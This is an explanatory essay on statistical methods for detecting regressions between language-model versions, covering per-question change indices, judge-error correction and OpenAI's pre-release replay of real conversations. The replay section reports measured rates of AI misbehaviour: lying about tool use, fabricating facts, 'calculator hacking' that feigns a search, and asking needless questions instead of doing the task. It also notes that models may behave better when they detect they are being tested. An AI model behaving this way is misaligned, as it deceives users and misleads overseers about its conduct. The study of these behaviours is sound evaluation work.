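A developer who collects enough answers to the same question can tell whether it has become harder for the model. *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli's comparison of small open models, borrows the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology to do this. Psychologists use the index, which Jacobson and Truax published in 1991, to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli treats each exam question as a patient and the model's repeated answers as the measurements.

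The questions came from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics, and each model answered every one ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For each question,

index = (new share correct − old share correct) / S

where S is the standard error of the difference. Cacioli estimated S from how closely one half of a model's ten answers agreed with the other half. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

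The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised average accuracy by 2.8 points. By this measure, 15.3% of the questions became reliably easier and 12.7% became reliably harder. On half of the changed questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by at least nine. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a gap that large would occur about once in 25,000 comparisons, so chance can't explain these changes.

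The evidence for the smaller changes is much weaker, because the method uses the same S for every question. More than half of the questions had the same result in all 20 answers, which makes S so small that a gap of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. But on a question with a constant 50% chance of success, two sets of ten answers differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, and even with a 90% chance they do so about a quarter of the time. Cacioli considers the single S conservative, based on an analysis that calculated it separately by difficulty, but these figures suggest that the index labels many unchanged questions as changed.

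Cacioli's check against chance does not settle whether the observed differences are due to chance. When the version labels were randomly permuted, the 95th percentile for Qwen was 299 apparent deteriorations, more than the 254 observed. Swapping the labels on whole questions would produce that threshold, but this keeps the number of changed questions the same and tests only the direction of the changes. The paper also gives conflicting totals for the Llama update, with 426 changed questions in some places and 591 in others.

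Cacioli also had one answer per question from each Llama model at temperature 0, as in ordinary testing. Comparing these answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but the index classified 83 of them as unchanged. The comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that the index classified as changed. In the abstract, Cacioli describes the 83 as 25% of unchanged questions, but they are 25% of the flagged questions and about 5% of the unchanged ones.

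Xu and Wu used a stricter procedure on larger models. They asked three OpenAI models 900 questions 50 times each and tested every question separately. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. To find out how many questions would meet these criteria by chance, they shuffled the individual answers between versions 1,000 times. In at least 95% of the shuffles, none did.

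| Update | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

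This is good evidence that real improvements and real regressions occur together, even when the average rises. The shares are probably higher than they would be on everyday requests, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with questions that the models get right only some of the time, and rejected several well-known benchmarks that had too few of them. They also collected all the answers from one model before starting on the next, so a temporary change in OpenAI's service could look like a difference between versions.

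The method requires too many answers to be practical for finding rare regressions. Examining 900 questions took 135,000 answers. The method also does not count any change smaller than 20 percentage points, so an input whose failure probability rose from 1% to 10% would not be classed as worse.

A developer can instead look for change in groups of related inputs. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing regression tests, does this because one failed test is not enough to establish a regression in a model whose answers vary. Cacioli's results suggest that such groups can be informative. Llama 3.1 improved on more questions than it got worse on in economics, law and psychology but not in physics, while Qwen3 did so in all of these subjects except law.

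### Predicting which inputs will flip

Developers could use an easily computed signal that predicted negative flips to decide where to look for them. Sheng and Lu tested several candidate signals on five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the new model was much stronger. The six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP).

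Some signals, such as confidence, come from a single version. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen option or, for a longer answer, the average log-probability of the tokens. Other signals compare versions. Likelihood drift measures how much more probable a given answer is under one version than under the other, and representation drift measures how far the model's internal state has moved between versions.

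In their added-value test, Sheng and Lu checked whether adding a signal to the new version's confidence improves the prediction of negative flips. They fitted one predictor using confidence alone and another using confidence plus the signal, then compared the two on data not used for fitting. They scored each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip above a randomly chosen input that did not flip. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

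No signal was best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and most other signals added little. On MATH, likelihood drift helped in three of the five updates. Such comparisons helped most often in programming, where a fluent and confident answer can still fail its tests. The programming results are uncertain, though, because HumanEval had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update. Combining signals rarely did better than using the best one.

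These scores cover only questions that the old version answered correctly, and a developer doesn't know which those are before grading. On all MMLU-Pro questions, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, while a direct comparison of the probabilities that the two versions gave to each option scored 0.67 to 0.77. Sheng and Lu used only one answer per version, at temperature 0, so some of the flips may reflect near-ties between two answers rather than a lasting loss of ability.

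They then tried to prevent regressions by using the signals to send the 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk back to the old version. The table shows three cases. For comparison, choosing inputs at random would catch about 10% of the negative flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips caught using confidence | Flips caught using a comparison of versions | Change in accuracy using the comparison (points) |
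|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 |

Only the Gemma update showed a clear gain in accuracy, where the signal caught 5 of 17 flips. Going back to the old version on some inputs also gives up the new version's improvements on them, which cancelled out the benefit in the other two cases. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer using the method on a new update would probably do worse. For an audit, the signals could help decide which inputs to grade more heavily, but they are too unreliable to justify skipping the rest.

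### Detecting that a model has changed

Some monitoring methods test whether the model behind a service is still the same, which is an easier problem. They are useful to customers because a provider can change a model, its software or its hardware without announcing it.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some services also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate from one request to the next, so the method averages them over many requests and tests whether the averages have shifted. In experiments with altered copies of five open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for repeatedly running 100 questions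 from a benchmark.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed or described a change. The method also requires log-probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned them.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that needs only the text of the answers. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed list of prompts and converts each answer into a vector of numbers. It then compares two such sets of answers using energy distance, which subtracts the variation within each set from the variation between them, much like the comparison of grades above. In tests, the system detected a change of model, version, software or numerical precision at the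 next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

These methods can cost so little to run because an update usually alters all of a model's weights, so it is likely to affect even the reply to the prompt "x". For the same reason, detecting a change doesn't show which requests now go wrong, or whether any do. One of Stability Monitor's alerts came from a provider replacing failed hardware. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as an alarm to prompt a more thorough investigation. A developer releasing a new version already knows that the model has changed and needs that investigation instead.

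An alarm of this kind can also miss a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests. If it had affected requests at random, a monitor sending one request an hour would have encountered it about once every five days.

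## How much bias does an imperfect trigger check cause?

A trigger check can raise a false alarm by flagging an input on which both versions are equally likely to fail, or it can miss an input on which the update changed the likelihood of failure. False alarms require extra grading but don't necessarily bias the estimate of the overall effect. Misses do bias it, and grading more of the flagged inputs won't uncover them.

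Two rates describe the check's accuracy. Sensitivity, s, is the share of triggered inputs that it flags. Specificity, c, is the share of untriggered inputs that it leaves unflagged. If the trigger rate is p, the share of all inputs that the check flags is

f = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Suppose 0.1% of inputs are triggered, and the check has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In a million inputs, it produces these counts:

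| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Untriggered | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The check is right about 99% of the time, yet only 8% of its flags are correct.

### False alarms

Suppose that, as in the earlier audit, 30% of the triggered inputs are negative flips and 10% are positive flips. The triggered effect is then 20 percentage points, and the update causes 200 additional failures per million requests.

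If the developer grades all 10,890 flagged pairs, the false alarms cancel out, as surplus requests do in an A/B test. The 900 real cases contribute 180 additional failures, so the average effect among flagged inputs is 180 in 10,890, or 1.65 points. Multiplying this by the flagged share of 1.089% gives 180 failures per million. In symbols,

f × (sp × δ / f) = sp × δ

The shortfall of 20 failures comes from the 100 triggered inputs that the check missed.

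The cancellation fails if the developer measures the effect on one set of inputs and multiplies it by the share of inputs in another. Suppose a team reads the flagged pairs, discards those that differ only in wording, and measures an effect of 20 points on the rest. If it then multiplies 20 points by the 1.089% of inputs that the software flagged, it gets 2,178 additional failures per million, about 11 times the true number. It has to multiply instead by the share of all inputs left after the discards, which is 900 in a million.

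False alarms also make grading less efficient when the developer grades only some of the flagged pairs, since most of the sampled pairs will be untriggered. In this example, the developer needs to grade about 11 times as many pairs to match the precision of a perfect check.

### Misses

The estimate leaves out (1 − s) × p × (the average effect among missed inputs). If the missed inputs resemble those the check caught, a check with 90% sensitivity misses 10% of the effect, and dividing the estimate by 0.9 corrects it.

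The missed inputs may well differ from the flagged ones, though. Many checks measure how similar two answers are, and two long answers can differ only by a missing "not" or a dose of 50 mg in place of 5 mg. Suppose the failure rate rises by 80 points on the 100 missed inputs and falls by 5 points on the 900 flagged ones. The update then causes 35 additional failures per million inputs, but the developer, seeing only the flagged inputs, estimates 45 fewer. A check may also miss mainly harmless changes, in which case the loss is smaller than 10%. The developer can't tell which of these is true from sensitivity alone.

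Low sensitivity can make a result of zero meaningless. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model monitoring conversations between customers and AI agents handling transactions caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns, and it flagged nothing in one set of conversations. When a monitor flags nothing, no correction can recover the true defect rate without human labels. Even when a monitor with this sensitivity flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the monitor's specificity.

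### Correcting the trigger rate

Since f depends on p in a known way, a developer who knows the check's accuracy can solve for the trigger rate:

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The paper showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. In the example, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001, the correct value.

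The result depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the assumed specificity can make the estimated trigger rate negative or more than double it. If the true specificity is 99.1% and the developer assumes 99%, the flagged share is 0.989%, which is less than the 1% of false alarms the developer expects, and the estimated trigger rate is −0.012%. If the true specificity is 98.9%, the estimate is 0.21%, more than twice the correct value.

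Measuring specificity this accurately takes a lot of data. Testing the check on 50,000 inputs known to be untriggered would still leave a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points for a trigger rate of 0.1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in counting posts that break a platform's rules. When 0.1% of posts are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. The paper therefore sizes its validation samples by the number of non-violating posts they need.

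A survey of coronavirus infections shows how this can go wrong. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the participants and the county's population, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of reported cases. The evidence on the test's false-positive rate included 401 people known to be uninfected, two of whom tested positive. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which would explain all 50 positives in the survey. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) accounted for this uncertainty in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, and their 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0 to 1.8%.

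Small validation samples are still a problem when the condition is more common. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which an earlier study measured on only 32 uninfected people.

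*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a model to find pregnancies mentioned in police reports of car crashes. It treats a prevalence of about one in a thousand as too low for the correction, so it applies the correction only to reports that passed an earlier screening. This makes the corrected figure more stable, but it can't recover cases that the screening missed.

Unlike epidemiologists, AI developers can produce as many untriggered pairs as they like, by comparing the old version with itself. The share of these pairs that the check flags is its false-alarm rate. A million such pairs would reduce the standard error from this source to about 0.01 points. But the new version may phrase everything slightly differently, even where it is no more likely to fail. If this raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, the estimated trigger rate doubles again, however many times the developer runs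 the old version.

Even with a correct trigger rate, the developer would not know the effect on the inputs the check missed unless someone graded some of them.

### Grading a sample of the unflagged inputs

The check puts every input into one of two groups, so the overall effect is a weighted average:

Δ = f × (average effect among flagged inputs) + (1 − f) × (average effect among unflagged inputs)

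If the developer grades a random sample from each group, both averages are unbiased, and so is the total. The formula doesn't use the check's sensitivity or specificity, so the estimate would be unbiased even if the check flagged inputs at random, although the check would then be useless. A better check reduces the variance of the estimate by putting most of the flips in a small group that the developer can sample heavily.

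The next table shows the results for a million inputs when the developer grades 1,000 flagged pairs and 3,000 unflagged ones. The specificity is always 99%, the true effect is 200 extra failures per million, and the inputs that the check misses are like the ones it catches.

| Sensitivity of the check | Average estimate from flagged inputs only | Average estimate from both groups | Standard error, both groups |
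|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 198 | 200 | 75 |
| 90% | 180 | 200 | 131 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 261 |
| No check, 4,000 random pairs | – | 200 | 316 |

With 90% sensitivity, the check makes 4,000 graded pairs as informative as about 23,000 random ones. The standard error is still large, because three-quarters of the variance comes from the unflagged group. Each of the 3,000 sampled unflagged pairs represents about 330 inputs, so a single negative flip among them adds about 330 failures per million to the estimate, more than the true effect.

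About 89% of such samples would contain no flips, and the developer would get an estimate of around 180. In most of the others, a single flip would move the estimate up or down by 330. The estimates are correct on average, but few are close to 200. The standard error is also misleading, because the usual formula calculates it from the variation in the sample. If all 3,000 pairs show no change, the unflagged group appears to contribute no uncertainty.

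If 3,000 unflagged pairs contain no negative flips, the upper limit on the missed share is about 0.1% at the 95% confidence level, because a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time if 0.1% of unflagged inputs were negative flips. A missed share of 0.1% would be as large as the entire trigger rate and would mean almost 1,000 additional failures per million inputs, about five times the true effect. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 pairs with no negative flips.

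The developer can reduce the grading needed by sampling some unflagged inputs more heavily than others. Pairs with identical text need no grading, because identical answers must get identical grades. If this applies to 90% of the unflagged pairs, only about 99,000 inputs could still be missed flips, and 3,000 clean pairs sampled from these limit the missed flips to about 100 per million. This helps most when answers are short, because long answers are rarely identical.

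If the check produces a score, the developer can also sample more pairs from just below the threshold. Suppose 90 of the 100 missed inputs are in the 2% of unflagged inputs with the highest scores. Grading 1,000 pairs from this band and 2,000 from the rest reduces the standard error of the total from 131 to 81. *Counting the Uncounted* uses a similar design, taking extra samples from the range in which its model is least certain and weighting each report by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that the heavily sampled range isn't overcounted. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that the ideal design would sample only the defective cases, which would require knowing the labels in advance. The developer still needs a small random sample from the lowest-scoring inputs, because the check may give its worst misses very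 low scores.

A heavily targeted sample can answer only some questions. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how people express grievances, keeps three samples of sentences separate. It uses sentences that score high on a word list to measure how often the list is wrong when it finds something, sentences that score low to measure what the list misses, and a uniform random sample to measure how common each grievance is. Pooling the three without weights would make grievances seem more or less common than they are.

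### When the grader makes mistakes

So far the grades have been correct. In practice, the grader is often another language model, which developers call a judge, and it makes mistakes of its own. Let a be the share of real failures that the grader marks as failures, and b the share of good answers that it wrongly marks as failures. For a version with true failure rate q, the measured failure rate is

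b + (a − b) × q

The difference a − b is Youden's J, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. It equals s + c − 1 in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

If the grader is equally accurate on both versions, b cancels when the developer subtracts one measured rate from the other, leaving a measured change of J × Δ. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of good answers has a J of 0.85. With that grader, a true rise of 200 failures per million would appear as a rise of 170, which is too small but in the right direction.

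Unequal grading errors can make a regression appear where none exists. Suppose both versions fail 5% of the time, but the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the old version's good answers and 6% of the new version's, perhaps because it penalizes a new style of formatting. If it grades every answer, the new version will appear to fail 9,500 more times per million answers.

Grading only the pairs that differ limits this error, because an ungraded pair counts as no change. The table assumes the same one-point difference in wrongful rejections.

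| Pairs that the grader sees | False additional failures per million |
|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | about 9,500 |
| The 10,890 flagged pairs | about 100 |
| The 1,000 triggered pairs, with a perfect check | about 8 |

False alarms can therefore add bias when the grader favours one version, because each one is another input it can misgrade. Their effect cancels when grades are correct. Here they account for most of the 100 false failures, a total half the size of the true effect.

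The sample of unflagged inputs creates a bigger problem because it represents almost 99% of traffic. Using the same grader on it would bring back about 9,400 of the false failures. In 3,000 unflagged pairs, the grader would report about 28 more negative flips than positive ones, all spurious. A developer who samples unflagged inputs to correct for missed triggers needs much more accurate grading for that sample, probably by people. If people reviewed only the apparent flips, they would remove the spurious ones but not recover real flips that the grader missed.

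Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, shows that a grader can also distort a comparison without favouring either version, because the result depends on its accuracy on the tasks where the versions' outcomes differ. In the earlier audit, 400 graded pairs contained 120 negative flips and 40 positive flips. If J is 0.3 on the inputs that got worse and 0.9 on those that got better, the grader reports on average a net loss of 36 on the first group and a net gain of 36 on the second. These cancel, so on average its results show no regression. This could happen if the new failures are subtle errors and the old ones were obvious crashes.

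Li also measured how often graders' errors differ between versions. The main data came from 20 pairs of successive configurations of a coding agent, each tested on 250 software issues. Running the project's own tests showed whether each fix worked, and three model judges assessed the same fixes without running them. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judge's error rates differed detectably between the two versions in a way that affected the comparison.

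In eight of the 60 combinations, the confidence interval from the judge showed an improvement but the one from the tests did not. The judge may still be right, since 250 issues may be too few for the tests to confirm a small improvement. The judges also accepted failed fixes more often when the fixes came from more capable agents, which is more worrying for regression testing. A better model may write wrong answers that look more convincing, and a judge that accepts them would hide regressions in the new version. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of a different coding agent, but on the same 250 issues, and the study was observational.

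In a separate test on customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect whether the agent completed the task.

### Correcting a grader with human labels

If people grade a random subsample of the answers that a model has graded, the developer can estimate the model's average error and subtract it. This is a form of two-phase sampling, which statisticians also call double sampling. In machine learning it has become popular as prediction-powered inference, or PPI. The estimate is

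(average of the model's grades over all answers) + (average of human grade − model's grade over the subsample)

Suppose that, by the model's grades, the failure rate rose by 2.6 points among the 10,890 flagged pairs. People grade both answers in a random 1,000 of those pairs and find that the model's grades overstate the rise by 0.95 points on average. The corrected effect is 1.65 points, and multiplying it by the flagged share gives 180 additional failures per million. The correction needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity, and it is unbiased however bad the model's grades are.

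Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that this formula is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's contribution by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance, so a poor grader has little influence. Mozer shows that PPI++ matches another established survey method. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same connections and also links PPI++ to earlier work on double sampling.

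Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that when each grade is pass or fail, the best-tuned PPI++ is as precise in large samples as any method of this kind can be. PPI++ is then equivalent to splitting the answers by the model's verdict, averaging the human grades in each group, and weighting the two averages by the groups' sizes, which is the same calculation as adding the flagged and unflagged groups above.

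These methods usually assume that people label a random subsample, which is a poor design for rare triggers. If the developer grades 4,000 random pairs and uses the flags only in the formula, the standard error falls from 316 to about 315, because only about 44 of those pairs are flagged. Grading 1,000 flagged and 3,000 unflagged pairs reduces it to 131. Mozer recommends using survey theory to choose the sample, in particular Neyman's rule of sampling more heavily where outcomes vary more. In this example, the rule gives 955 flagged and 3,045 unflagged pairs, close to the split in the table.

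Chen and colleagues compared the corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used two model judges and three pairs of models, labelled a random 10% of the votes, and repeated this 1,000 times. A valid 90% interval should contain the true win rate in about 90% of repetitions.

| Method | How often the interval contained the true rate | Average width of the interval |
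|---|---|---|
| Model's verdicts, uncorrected | ranged from 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ and equivalents | about 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the range from 0 to 1, so they were almost uninformative. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and dividing by such a small J magnifies the noise.

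The PPI++ intervals were valid but no narrower than human votes alone would have given, so the model judges did not save any human work on these data. Each comparison used 41 to 49 human labels, for which the standard formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reached a similar conclusion with the Rogan–Gladen method. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials on an earlier set of Chatbot Arena votes. But none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to give a corrected estimate with lower variance than an estimate made directly from the same number of human labels. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

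Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen to PPI because it can reuse old labels. If 25% of the old human-labelled answers were failures but 50% of the new answers are, PPI is biased, because the model's average error depends on the mix of good and bad answers. Rogan–Gladen is still valid if a and b have not changed. This advantage doesn't matter if a developer draws the human-labelled sample from the same answers that the model grades, because the mix is then the same.

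### Why old labels can make a comparison worse

People have often already graded the old version's answers, so a developer might use those labels to estimate the grader's error rates and apply them to the new version. Li calculates the bias that results if the error rates differ between versions. The correction removes the shrinkage caused by equal errors, but it divides the bias from unequal errors by J. If unequal errors shift the comparison by 4 points and J is 0.5, the corrected comparison is wrong by 8 points.

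On the coding agents, calibrating with the old version's labels increased the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of this increase may be noise, because the correction also magnifies the uncertainty in the estimated error rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an extreme example. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge was hardly better than guessing on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, but had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's.

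The models came from different companies, so two versions of one model would probably differ less. But the shared correction also failed in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was not significant. It put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. So when the true change is small, the lack of a significant difference between the models' error rates is not enough to justify using the same rates for both.

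More labels do not remove the bias if the developer pools them across versions. Mozer shows that applying one average correction to both groups in an experiment leaves a bias equal to the difference between the groups' average errors. The pooled correction adds the same amount to both averages, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. The developer can avoid this bias by calculating a separate correction for each version from human grades of that version's answers. Edwards and colleagues give the same advice for the Rogan–Gladen estimator when accuracy differs between groups.

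Using separate corrections, Fiedler got the direction of the difference right in biology but overestimated its size. PPI++ estimated that Gemma was 14.9 points ahead, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8 points. Fiedler advises treating any estimate with caution when the judge is this poor.

Li recommends a paired audit, in which people or tests establish the correct grades for both versions on the same sample of tasks. The judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can then add some precision. With 80 labelled tasks, the verdicts made the confidence interval only 5% narrower, about the same gain as labelling nine more tasks. Two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has few real differences to detect among its own errors.

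## What has replaying real conversations shown?

OpenAI has tested part of the proposal on ChatGPT traffic. In a method it calls Deployment Simulation, the company replays past conversations through a new model before release and counts the bad answers. It then compares those counts with what happens after the release. The method includes the random sample and the replay, but not the trigger check.

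### How Deployment Simulation works

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old version. They delete everything after each chosen message and call what remains a prefix. The new version then writes the next answer, which no user sees.

An automated audit searches these answers for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour. The team also tracks 20 known kinds. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. For each of the 20, GPT-5 Thinking uses a fixed grading instruction to judge whether the new answer is an example. The share of answers it flags is the forecast of how often the behaviour will occur after release. After release, the team applies the same instructions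 to the new version's real conversations.

The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The data cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and exclude business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

The team publicly registered its predictions for GPT-5.4. It filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and filed a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

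### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, such a forecast would be 15 or 6.7. OpenAI says tail errors can be "roughly 10x larger". The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

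| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 after release | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

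The first row shows a real regression that replay measured almost exactly. Lying about tools became three times as common but still affected only about 1 answer in 500. The last row, calculator hacking, has the largest error, a factor of 21. In this behavior, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was for a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

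Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all tracked behaviours that changed this much, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

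This advantage depends on only two kinds of content. In five cases, three about extremism and two about violent wrongdoing, replay was right and the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never occurred. An exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.06, and even that treats repeated results for the same kind of content as independent. On extremism, none of the models failed any challenging prompt, so that test predicted no change. Replay also flagged few answers about extremism. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 0.8 and 1.3 per 100,000, which would be only a few flagged answers for each model if each replay covered 200,000 conversations.

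A simpler rival is to assume that nothing will change. The registered test scored each forecast p against the K flagged answers among N real ones:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Replay scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and most of the remaining difference came from its error on calculator hacking.

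Replay was closer than the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but on only 3 of the other 9. The first figure somewhat overstates replay's advantage, because the no-change forecast must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold on those 11 behaviours, and a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change that much. However, a no-change forecast can never predict a regression.

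Replay also estimated the rates better than the challenging prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only complete set made before the release, were not significantly better than either rival.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success, with calculator hacking. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had run it then. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

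Replay also makes tests harder for a model to detect, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects one. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and 5.1% of replayed ones. For conventional test sets, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because replay does not reproduce the conditions of the real service, or because users send the new version different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, using prefixes from its own conversations. Let A be the replayed rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, B the replayed rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes, and C the rate in GPT-5.4's real answers. Then

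A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A/B is the error from the change in conversations, and B/C is the error from the replay conditions. The two can offset each other. For example, if replay halves the rate of a behaviour and the older prefixes double it, the forecast will be exactly right.

The largest errors came mainly from the replay conditions. With perfect replay conditions, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it. Tool use is harder to reproduce, because a web search today may not return what it returned last month.

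The change in conversations might matter less if the prefixes were more recent. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions.

These errors affect how a developer should compare versions. Real answers contained harassment at a rate of 56.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 63.4 for GPT-5.4, a rise of 13%. The replayed rates were 37.6 and 36.5, so comparing the two replays would show hardly any change, while comparing GPT-5.4's replay with GPT-5.2's real answers would show a fall of a third. If a developer uses stored answers from the old version and replays only the new one, the comparison mixes the effect of the update with the errors of the replay. Replaying both versions under the same conditions removes much of this problem.

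### How accurate the graders were

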